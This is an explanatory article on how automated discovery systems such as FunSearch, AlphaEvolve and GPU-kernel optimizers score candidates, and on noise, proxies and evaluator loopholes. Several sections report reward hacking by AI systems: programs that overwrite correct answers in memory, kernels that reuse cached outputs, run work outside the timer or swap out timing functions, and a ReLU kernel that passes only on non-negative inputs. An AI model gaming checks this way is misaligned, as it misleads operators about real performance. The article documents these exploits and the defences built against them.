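# Scoring automated discovery by real-world measurements instead of formal checks

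## How a search program scores its candidates

Automated discovery systems are computer programs that search for better algorithms, designs or recipes. Each runs a generate-and-test loop, in which the program proposes candidates, gives each one a numerical score, and uses the scores to propose better ones. A candidate can be a piece of software, a circuit, a chemical recipe or a website configuration. The scorer, also called an evaluator or fitness function, is whatever produces the score used to select candidates.

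This search loop is older than the language models now used in it. In genetic programming, computer scientists evolved programs through random mutation and selection, and had to work out by hand which mutations might make sense for each problem. A large language model (LLM), trained on large amounts of code, can propose edits that look more like a programmer's. The operator still supplies the scorer, and the loop improves only what the scorer measures.

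### The loop in FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, is the standard historical example of such a loop with an exact scorer. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The problem concerns points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Points are added coordinate by coordinate, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three different ones add up to zero, or equivalently, no three lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, it has 4 of the 9 points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

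FunSearch searches for a short program, called the priority function, that assigns a number to every point. Fixed code, which the researchers wrote by hand, uses these numbers to build a set. It starts with an empty set, adds the point with the highest priority, rules out every point that would now complete a line, and repeats until no points are left to add.

1. **Sample.** The database keeps earlier priority functions in ten separate populations, or islands. The program picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, with better odds for high scores and short code.
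2. **Prompt.** It places the two in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, as versions 0 and 1, and adds the empty heading of a version 2.
3. **Propose.** A language model writes the body of version 2. The team used Codey, a Google model for code, with no extra training on the problem.
4. **Run.** An evaluator executes the new function in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet connection, and normally stops it after 30 seconds.
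5. **Score.** The score is the number of points in the set that comes out.
6. **Store.** Functions that crash or return invalid output drop out. The rest join the island their parents came from. Every four hours the program empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving one.

After about a million proposals, the search produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

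In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the team tested which parts of the loop were necessary. They used the related problem of finding "admissible sets", which are patterns for combining small cap sets into large ones. The full loop found the largest possible set in 2 of 5 runs. No run found it when the researchers kept giving the model the same starting prompt instead of feeding scored programs back into it. Replacing the language model with random mutations also failed, even after more than 50 million programs. So the result depended on both the model's proposals and the scorer's feedback. The team estimated that an experiment with two million proposals cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program, including the language model.

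The scorer should also be fast and give graded scores, according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show which failed candidates came closer to succeeding, so the search has nothing to build on. They consider theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because there was no obvious way to give partial credit to an unfinished proof.

The cap set scorer is a closed check, meaning its result depends only on the candidate and fixed data, so anyone can repeat it exactly without trusting Google DeepMind's code. To confirm a set of 512 points, a computer goes through all 130,816 pairs, finds the one point that would complete each line, and checks that it is not in the set. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, ran the published membership rule over all 6,561 points and matched the resulting set exactly to the two outer layers of a new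 cap set in nine dimensions. The new set has 1,104 points, compared with the previous record of 1,082. In eight dimensions, 512 remains the largest reported size.

FunSearch's other cap set result has since been improved. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like a constant to the power n, and FunSearch's admissible sets had raised the proven lower bound on that constant from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved that the constant exceeds 2.2292, again with a certificate that a computer can verify using whole-number arithmetic.

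Later systems kept this loop but changed parts of it. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) groups FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which by default write each candidate in a single request to the model. The paper's own system uses an agent that persists across steps and runs its own experiments between formal evaluations.

### Five kinds of scorer

Few practical problems allow a check as clean as counting points. The table orders scorers by how much their results depend on things outside the candidate. Costs and times are rough estimates and vary considerably within each row.

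| Scorer | Repeats exactly? | Cost | Time | Alters anything outside the computer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed check | Yes | Computing | Seconds to hours | No |
| Simulator score | Yes, with fixed settings and random seeds | Computing, plus building the simulator | Seconds to days | No |
| Measured score | Only within measurement error | Equipment, materials, staff | Milliseconds for a program, days or weeks for an experiment | Wear, used-up materials, sometimes damage |
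| Live score | No | Harm to users or revenue from bad candidates | Hours to weeks | Yes, real people or production machines get the candidate |
| Live score where the environment reacts | No, since the first trial changes the conditions of the second | The same, plus delayed effects | Weeks to months, perhaps with no settled value | Yes, and the change can outlast the trial |

A simulator score comes from a model of the real system or a replay of its past records. *Materials science in the era of large language models* discusses Eureka alongside FunSearch. Eureka used a language model to write reward functions, the formulas that score a learning robot's performance. It tested them on simulated robots and tracked quantities such as how long a robot stayed upright. That time depends on how the simulator represents weight and friction. If the simulator gets friction wrong, every run contains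 the same error, so repeating the runs will not reveal it, and a search may well settle on candidates that score well because of it.

A measured score is a reading from physical equipment, such as a running time or a protein yield. Repeated readings differ slightly because chips heat up and instruments drift. Running a candidate can also damage the equipment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fusion controller, trained by trial and reward, that held the plasma in a real reactor steady for two seconds, which physicists had doubted it could do. The controller used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and this caused so much mechanical strain that the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again.

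Live scores come from real users, customers or production machines while the candidate is in use. They are usually measured with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the candidate and others the current version. Randomization makes the two groups alike on average, so holidays and news events that affect both at once don't bias the comparison. However, the test can't be repeated with the same users on the same day.

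Researchers call a scorer performative when the environment reacts to the candidate being scored. Even a perfect A/B test may then soon be out of date. For example, if a new search ranking favours long pages, publishers may lengthen theirs, so the ranking is then applied to different pages from those it was tested on.

### What the number stands for

The table is not ordered by merit. Operators often optimize a proxy metric, which is easier to measure, instead of the target metric, which is what they actually want. For cap sets the two are the same, because mathematicians want a large set and the score is its size. A shop that wants customers to come back next year has no closed check for that, and the best proxy it can compute offline may be a poor one. A live score is noisier and riskier but can be much closer to the target, which is the main reason to use one.

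Even an exactly computed score can be a proxy. The FunSearch team also evolved rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, where each item has to go into a bin as it arrives. The score was exact for the 20 lists of items in the training set, but a user of such a rule cares about future lists. The researchers therefore used 20 further lists to choose among the evolved rules, then tested the chosen rule on a held-out set, meaning cases kept out of the search to check whether its gains are general. The gain carried over to lists several times longer than those in training. On the longest held-out lists, the evolved rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for "best fit", a common rule that puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space.

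Operators often add a guardrail metric, a quantity that a candidate must not worsen beyond a set limit, however good its main score. An online shop might reject any page design that slows loading by more than a tenth of a second, even if it increases sales. Mechanical strain would have been a sensible guardrail for the fusion controller, but the physicists didn't write it down because it seemed too obvious to them. The team eventually stopped the controller from using the extra coils and trained it again.

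Closed checks are also vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that evolved programs altered their own input arguments, or returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and overwrote it with something easier to match. The code that applies a definition may have loopholes even when the definition itself has none, as with cap sets. A re-check like Holden's is valuable because it starts from the published set and bypasses the original scoring code.

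### The best of many noisy scores

Measured and live scores bring a further problem, which arises even when the scorer is honest and nobody games it. Suppose 100 candidate programs are all equally fast, and the operator times each of them once, with a random error of 1% (one standard deviation of a bell curve). The top place goes to the program with the luckiest error. A timing that comes out at least 2.5% too fast occurs about once in 160 tries, so in a batch of 100 an error of about that size is no surprise. The average size of the largest of n such errors, in units of the standard deviation, is

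$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx ,$$

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that an error stays below x. One error takes the value x, the other n − 1 stay below it, and any of the n could be the largest. For 100 candidates the formula gives 2.5, so the winner looks about 2.5% faster than it is. For 1,000 candidates the figure is 3.2%, and for a million, the scale of a FunSearch run, about 4.9%. All of it is illusion, since by assumption no program was faster than any other.

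Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the term to loops driven by language models.

Real differences between candidates reduce the effect but don't remove it. If the true speeds vary by 1%, as much as the timing error, the apparent best of 100 candidates looks 3.5% faster than the average but is really about 1.8% faster. If they vary by only 0.5%, it looks 2.8% faster but is really about 0.6% faster. A search that has already found the easy improvements is probably closer to the second case.

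Timing every program 25 times and taking the mean cuts the measurement error to 0.2% and the apparent advantage of the top scorer among 100 equally fast programs to 0.5%, but it requires 25 times as many runs. Retiming only the winner and reporting only the new measurements takes fewer runs and gives a fair estimate of that program's speed, though a better program may have been eliminated in the first round. Either method adds almost no time when a program runs in milliseconds, but repeating a two-week A/B test or regrowing a protein that takes days to grow can double the length of the project.

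An exact check has no such error. Chance had a large effect on what FunSearch found, and 136 of its 140 runs fell short of the best result, 512 points. But chance did not affect the score, since recounting the points gives the same number.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) described a successor to FunSearch and put tasks that need manual experimentation out of scope, because they lack an automatic scorer. Since then, laboratories have automated more of their experiments, and companies already run A/B tests automatically. The question is whether discovery systems are moving from closed checks towards scoring by live users, and how that would affect their results.

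## AlphaEvolve, one system with several kinds of scorer

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, runs the same kind of generate-and-test loop, but engineers have used it with exact checks, simulators and timings on real chips. The rest of the loop changes little between tasks, so AlphaEvolve's results allow a fairly direct comparison of scorers.

### The evaluate function

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that the search may change, and writes a function called `evaluate`. This function takes a candidate program, runs the user's tests on it, and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve tries to maximize these numbers, so to favor short running times, the function returns the running time with a minus sign.

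FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and scoring a candidate could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each candidate. This is practical because AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models and needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. At those upper limits, a million FunSearch candidates would take about 333,000 processor-hours, and 3,000 AlphaEvolve candidates would take 300,000. For a similar total, AlphaEvolve can use a scorer that takes 300 times as much computation per candidate, such as one that trains and tests a neural network.

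An optional evaluation cascade saves some of this computing. The user arranges test cases in order of difficulty, and a candidate reaches the next stage only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. The cascade can then reject a faulty program in seconds instead of hours. But it also throws out any candidate that does poorly on small cases but would have done well on large ones.

Users can also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as the simplicity of a program. AlphaEvolve either adds the grade to the other scores or uses it to discard candidates that fail. It can also use language models to grade ideas, but Novikov and colleagues have not optimized it for this.

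The team's exclusion of manual experiments mainly affects the natural sciences, where researchers can simulate or automate only some of their work. Physical measurements can still provide scores if no person has to carry them out, and one search in the same paper used scores measured on real chips.

### Exact checks for mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers, which also works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49.

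AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by evolving an optimization program that searches for such methods. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points. The score combined the lowest number of multiplications reached with the share of starts that reached it. The evaluator also rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number so that the method would be exact. Anyone can confirm such a method by multiplying out its formulas. The search improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes.

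Novikov and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

For many of these problems, too, the candidates were search programs, each with a fixed time limit such as 1,000 seconds. A search program can find a better construction on a faster processor or with a lucky start, so its score is slightly noisy. The construction itself still gets a closed check, as FunSearch's cap sets did.

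### Replayed workloads for data centres

Borg is the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half of its processors are idle, and engineers call the idle part stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that gives each suitable machine a priority for the next job:

$$s = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

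The variable c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of c/m and m/c is at least 2, and equals 2 only when c and m are equal. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of both resources. A machine where the job takes 20% of each gets a priority of −2.4, while one where it takes 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory gets −4.75. Borg would choose the first machine unless its other objectives outweighed the difference.

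The search scored each candidate rule in a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of jobs and machine capacity from across Google's fleet. The team then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the rule in use, and installed it across the fleet. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025, according to Novikov and colleagues, the rule had been in production for more than a year.

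So the fleet measurement checked one finished rule and did not guide the search. The team published no simulator estimate to compare with the 0.7%, so it is hard to judge how accurate the simulator was. Replaying old workloads is probably still a fair way to test a new rule, because the jobs that arrive depend little on which machines ran the earlier ones.

### Running time on real chips

Google trains its Gemini language models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that it designs for machine learning. Much of the work is matrix multiplication. A kernel, a small program for one operation, does this multiplication in blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the compiler. Engineers had either tuned the tile size separately for each shape or written general rules by hand.

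AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule using a measured score, the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, used half of them in the search and held out the rest. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. It also cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for roughly a twentieth of that time.

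Novikov and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the held-out shapes or how many times they timed each candidate. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain much of a 23% gain, but it would matter more for someone seeking a further 1% gain on the same kernel.

The scheduling and tiling results were both "correct by construction", meaning that the search could change only choices that don't affect correctness. Borg's new rule ranks machines that Borg has already found to be free and able to run the job. The tiling rule divides the same multiplication into different pieces. At worst, a candidate is slow or wasteful, so the evaluator only has to measure performance. This also prevents an easy form of reward hacking, in which a program gets faster by skipping part of its work. A rule could still perform badly on new cases, so both searches needed held-out data.

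### Code and circuits that a search can break

Attention is the central computation in the neural networks behind most language models, and FlashAttention is a common way to implement it. Google's compiler turns FlashAttention code into low-level instructions. AlphaEvolve edited those instructions directly to make them run faster for one model configuration on graphics processors. Novikov and colleagues don't describe how they timed the candidates, but they presumably ran them on those processors.

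Almost any edit here could produce wrong answers, so the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original code's on random inputs. Because random tests can miss rare failures, human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. This was a human gate, a step where a person must approve a candidate before it goes further. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code around it became 15% faster.

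AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of the design of an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption, and the final proposal had to pass verification that the circuit still did the same job. The chip didn't exist yet, so the area and power figures probably came from design software, although Novikov and colleagues don't name their source. The search found some unnecessary bits to remove, and TPU designers checked and accepted the change. Software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would likely have had it anyway.

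### The impact report of May 2026

A year after the first paper, Novikov and colleagues published a report on AlphaEvolve's uses. It contains more results but much less about how the searches scored their candidates.

Spanner, a Google database, first writes new data in small batches and later merges them into larger sorted files, a process called compaction. Each merge rewrites old data, which increases "write amplification", the ratio of data written to storage to data users asked to store. AlphaEvolve's new compaction rules reduced write amplification by 20%. The team did not disclose whether the search ran on production databases, test machines or recorded requests, or where it measured the reduction.

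Another result concerns the AC optimal power flow problem, in which a grid operator looks for the cheapest generator settings that satisfy the physics of alternating current and the limits of the equipment. Google had trained a neural network to propose settings, but only 14% of its proposals were feasible, meaning they met all the constraints. After AlphaEvolve's changes, more than 88% were. *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* describes this work as a demonstration in simulations, so the 88% figure doesn't come from a working grid. Neither account gives the score that guided the search.

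The same report credits AlphaEvolve with compiler ideas that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. *Magellan* (January 2026) may describe the work behind this result. In that paper, AlphaEvolve evolved rules for a compiler that Google uses internally, and each candidate's results went back into the search. If the score was the size of the compiled program, it was a closed check, but Novikov and colleagues don't link the 9% to a particular experiment.

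A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a replacement policy decides what to remove when the cache is full. In *ArchAgent* (2026), AlphaEvolve wrote replacement policies for ChampSim, a simulator that replays recorded activity from real programs. The main score was the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) reports simulator scores 0.9% higher than those of the best earlier policies on a standard set of programs for a single processor core, and 5.3% higher on recorded Google workloads for several cores.

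*CHIA* (2026) reports that in an early ArchAgent experiment, AlphaEvolve exploited a poorly enforced check to drop memory traffic, which the simulator recorded as better performance. In principle, a replacement policy is correct by construction, because removing data from a cache makes a program slower but not wrong, but this holds only if the surrounding code prevents a candidate from doing anything else.

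### Quantum circuits for the Willow chip

The impact report also credits AlphaEvolve with quantum circuits that have ten times lower error than conventionally optimized ones and made it possible to simulate molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor. The search for these circuits did not use Willow to score candidates.

Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes*, wanted to find the angle between the two rings of a small organic molecule. They measured a magnetic signal from the molecule and compared it with simulated signals for nine models of how the rings turn. Each simulation had to track 15 interacting atomic nuclei. A quantum circuit can approximate this by dividing the process into short steps. More steps generally improve the approximation but require more gates, the basic operations of a quantum computer,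 and each gate adds noise on a real chip.

AlphaEvolve evolved Python code that generates the circuits. An ordinary computer simulated them and compared their output with exact reference data calculated beforehand. The score was the average difference, and the number of gates was limited. To save time, the evaluator used 250 random starting states instead of all 32,768. It kept the same random seeds throughout so that chance would not favour any candidate. The evolved circuits had a mean error of 0.82%, compared with 10.4% for a standard method.

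Only the finished circuits ran on Willow. They gave an angle of 40° ± 3°, compared with 41.5° from an ordinary computer. The chip's output differed from an exact simulation of the same circuits by about 0.05, which is about six times the circuits' own remaining error of 0.0084. The tenfold improvement therefore refers to the circuits' mathematical accuracy. Hardware noise had become the larger source of error, and the score covered it only indirectly, through the gate limit.

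This scorer is also limited to small molecules, because it needs exact reference data that ordinary computers can't produce for large ones, where a quantum computer would be most useful. The evolved code often fails outside the range of its training data, so Zhang and colleagues hope that people can read it, understand its methods and apply them to larger systems.

### Customers who run their own scorers

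Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and to all cloud customers in July 2026. Google supplies the language models, the database of programs and the prompts. Customers are responsible for designing and building the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer's computer requests a candidate program, scores it and sends back the scores, so sensitive data and equipment can stay with the customer.

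Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) point out in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the evaluator can run anywhere. In principle, it could control a laboratory robot or change a live website. However, the product's settings suit much faster scorers. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends stopping any candidate that runs longer than 30 minutes and giving it a large penalty score. An experiment can last at most seven days, with at most 30 candidates in progress at once, and it pauses after a few hours without activity. These limits allow a search that spends 100 compute-hours on each candidate, if 200 processors share the work for half an hour, but they rule out a two-week A/B test of each candidate.

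Google Cloud also advises customers to make the evaluator fully deterministic, so that the same code and input always get the same score. But one of its example metrics is latency, the time a program takes to respond, which varies from run to run. A customer who wants faster code can't follow this advice literally and has to repeat the timings or accept that luck will have some effect on which programs are selected.

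The announcement includes accounts from customers, with varying amounts of detail about their scorers:

| Customer | Task | What scored the candidates | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Kernels for scientific computing | Runs on the Frontier supercomputer's own graphics processors, with rules on numerical accuracy | No figure |
| Coolblue, a retailer | Forecasts of demand | Forecast error over 28 days, with a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low; probably on past sales | Over 5% less error |
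| WPP, an advertising group | Predicting the success of campaigns | Prediction accuracy, apparently on past campaign data | 5–10% better accuracy |
| Klarna, a payments company | Training a large model | Not stated; goals included training speed and model quality | Twice the speed |
| FM Logistic | Routes through warehouses | Not stated | 10.4% |

Oak Ridge's search clearly used measured scores. None of the customers in the announcement reports a search that took its scores from live users. WPP's case comes closest, but its candidates were models for predicting how people would respond to campaigns, and WPP doesn't describe testing each one on new audiences.

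These figures all come from Google or its customers, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes. The article also warns of reward hacking, such as fast code with errors that the tests don't catch. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, still has its engineers choose the benchmark, review the code and decide whether to release it.

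## GPU code scored by running time

AlphaEvolve's tiling rules could not produce wrong answers, but most other groups that search for faster kernels let a language model write the whole kernel. Their scorers therefore have to check that the code produces correct results, in addition to timing it. Some of the largest reported speedups came from code that passed a weak check without doing the required computation.

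Most of this research concerns graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Programmers usually write GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python. PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks, includes kernels for standard operations. Each of the 250 problems in KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, is to write kernels that compute the same results as a given PyTorch program, but faster.

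### How a kernel gets its score

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, a revision of that benchmark by researchers at Meta and Stanford, score each kernel in five steps:

1. The evaluator compiles the code. A kernel that doesn't compile fails.
2. It runs the kernel and the original PyTorch program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Computers round their results, and adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so an exact match would be too strict. The outputs may differ by 0.001 plus 0.1% of the correct value.
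3. It runs the kernel three times without recording the time. This lets the chip's clock speed settle and loads data into its caches.
4. It times ten more runs and takes the mean.
5. It divides the baseline's time by the kernel's. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds and the kernel takes 2, the speedup is 1.5×.

Zhang and colleagues combine the speedups from many problems into one figure using the geometric mean, which multiplies the n speedups together and takes the nth root. A kernel that runs twice as fast and one that runs half as fast then average out to 1×. The ordinary mean would be 1.25×, which suggests a gain where there is none.

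### Conditions that change a timing

The same kernel can score very differently on another chip. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a language model to speed up kernels on Nvidia's A100, then timed the results on other GPUs. The mean speedup was 3.85× on the H100 but 2.38× on the H20. The medians were almost equal, at 1.32× and 1.34×, so a few very large speedups account for most of the difference between the means.

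Input size affects the score because starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, however little work it does. In the original KernelBench, the problem for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, ran for only 0.013 milliseconds. If 0.005 milliseconds of that were start-up time, a kernel that did the calculation twice as fast would take 0.009 milliseconds and score 1.4× instead of 2×. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, enlarged the inputs so that its simpler problems run for roughly 1 to 15 milliseconds, with the ReLU problem now taking 6.97 milliseconds.

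Repeated runs can also be unrealistically fast, because the data from one run may still be in the cache when the next begins. In a working model, other operations would have pushed it out. Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) clears the cache before every timed run by overwriting 256 megabytes of memory. It also locks the GPU's clock at 1,500 megahertz, since GPUs speed up and slow down with heat and power supply. This makes timings easier to compare but less like those in a data centre, where clock speeds usually vary.

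In *Metal-Sci*, a benchmark for Apple's chips, Gallego (2026) measured kernels as a percentage of the hardware's maximum speed. Some results shifted by tens of percentage points between sessions because of heat and cache contents. Gallego therefore timed the original and improved kernels in the same session and relied on the ratio between them.

A kernel's score depends as much on the choice of baseline as on the kernel itself. Recent Nvidia chips have special units for matrix multiplication, but PyTorch doesn't use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers unless the user changes one setting, which slightly reduces precision. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this setting makes PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of KernelBench problems. A kernel compared with the default baseline can therefore score well on those problems just by using these units.

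### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and then evolved them for speed. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, the system kept a log of the optimized kernels and combined parts of them in a final stage. Sakana AI claimed that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Lange's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the company's report, came with the best kernels and a dataset of all the kernels the search had found, so outsiders could time them again.

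The results didn't hold up. One user on X reran a kernel listed as 150 times faster and found it about three times slower than the baseline. The two measurements differ by a factor of about 450, far more than heat, cache contents or a different chip could plausibly explain.

The evaluation code had a flaw in how it handled memory. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has described the general pattern, in which the evaluator runs the PyTorch program and leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. If the candidate kernel then gets the same block of memory for its output, the old answer is still there. The evaluator ends up comparing the correct answer with itself, so it passes even a kernel that does nothing, which is extremely fast because it does no work.

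*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company had already come across this problem and thrown out some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. After the outside tests, Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had exploited memory in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system could also find other loopholes in the tasks. The company apologized, strengthened its evaluation code and said it would revise the paper. Fixing the exploits its own staff noticed had not been enough, and the correction came within days largely because anyone could run the published kernels.

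### Later exploits and defences

Lin and colleagues built SOL-ExecBench with this kind of failure in mind. They took 235 problems from 124 AI models and ran an agent-based optimizer on all of them. Their checks flagged 14.5% of the optimizer's submissions for reward hacking. The exploits fell into three groups:

| Exploit | How it lowers the recorded time | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the timed period | The code passes the calculation to a background process or to a separate queue on the chip that the timer doesn't track | Count active processes, ban separate queues, and wait for all work to finish before stopping the clock |
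| Stored answers | The code calculates the result once, during the correctness check, and returns a copy in the timed runs | Copy the inputs to new memory addresses before each run, and repeat the correctness check with random inputs |
| Changes to the measurement | The code replaces the timing function, or calculates at a lower precision than the task requires | Confirm that the timing functions are unchanged, and tighten the tolerance |

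Each submission also runs in its own process, so it can't affect the scoring of the next one. A language model reads the code beforehand to look for disguised exploits, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline. One drawback of these defences is that the ban on separate queues also excludes legitimate kernels that save time by running two calculations at once. Lin and colleagues accept this because large language model kernels seldom gain much from that overlap.

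The chip's speed limits provide another check, which works even when the exploit is unknown. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and the chip has a maximum rate for each. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the minimum total time is the larger figure, and any kernel that appears to finish faster has not done the work.

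SOL-ExecBench builds this limit into its score. If T_SOL is the minimum time that the hardware allows, T_b the baseline's time and T_k the candidate's, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\mathrm{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\mathrm{SOL}}}}$$

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A recorded time below the limit triggers an inspection. But the limit is an estimate that ignores the values in the input. If half of a matrix is zeros, a legitimate kernel can skip them and run faster than the limit.

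This score also better shows how much room is left for improvement. Across the benchmark, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the chip allowed. However, a fake speedup can still fall within the hardware limit, particularly if the baseline is slow, so checking against the limit doesn't replace a good correctness test.

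### A faster baseline and harder tests

KernelBench-Verified shows how much of a reported gain can come from a weak evaluation. Standard KernelBench testing draws its inputs at random between 0 and 1, so none are negative. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same shape as the test input. ReLU only changes negative numbers, so this output was correct on the test inputs, and the kernel recorded a speedup of 374×.

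Zhang and colleagues therefore required each kernel to be correct on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, the numbers multiplied by 3, the numbers multiplied by 0.01, and the numbers with their signs reversed. They kept the input shapes fixed, because writing a kernel for one particular shape is legitimate. They also let the PyTorch baseline use the chip's special matrix units.

The team compared seven language models in May 2026, timing the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts at each problem. Under the standard evaluation, GPT-5.5 had the best result, an average speedup of 1.43×. After both corrections, its average was 0.88×, slower than PyTorch overall, and no other model did better.

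Most of the fall came from the faster baseline. On problems that chain several operations together, it alone reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and adding the new tests lowered it to 0.85×. The tests mattered more for single operations such as ReLU, where shortcuts are easiest. Across the whole benchmark, the new baseline alone affected 21.2% of problems, the tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. An evaluator who stopped every exploit but kept a slow baseline could still report large speedups that users would not get.

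Despite the 0.88× figure, GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that beat the stronger baseline on 53% of problems. In a separate test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special units by default, it averaged 1.63× on the chained operations. The models also couldn't run their code and improve it, whereas a generate-and-test loop would let them. Zhang and colleagues expect that this feedback would raise the speeds, but also that a model could use it to learn which hidden tests it had failed and tailor its code to them.

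After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models checked the kernels' code for shortcuts and agreed on six suspects. A manual review confirmed that four were hacks. So the stricter tests had removed most of the shortcuts that this audit could recognize.

Zhang and colleagues also measured memory, which most kernel benchmarks ignore. They found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch. Such a kernel, even if fast, could crash a production system that already runs close to its memory limit, so peak memory would be a sensible guardrail metric.

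### Gains that disappear in a training run

A kernel can pass strict tests in isolation and still be useless in a real program. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from the company Weco AI for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measured how often this happens during a search. After every step, the agent saw a score that took little compute to produce, while the researchers hid a more realistic one from it.

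For 43 KernelBench tasks, the visible score was the kernel's speedup when measured alone, and the hidden score was the speedup in training a complete neural network that used the kernel. The study also included ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems from programming contests. On these tasks, the agent saw results on a few test cases, and the hidden score used the full set. Three language models each ran searches of 100 steps, and the researchers repeated every search three times. A kernel search counted as reward hacking if the visible speedup was above 1× but the hidden speedup was 1× or less, or if the hidden test failed.

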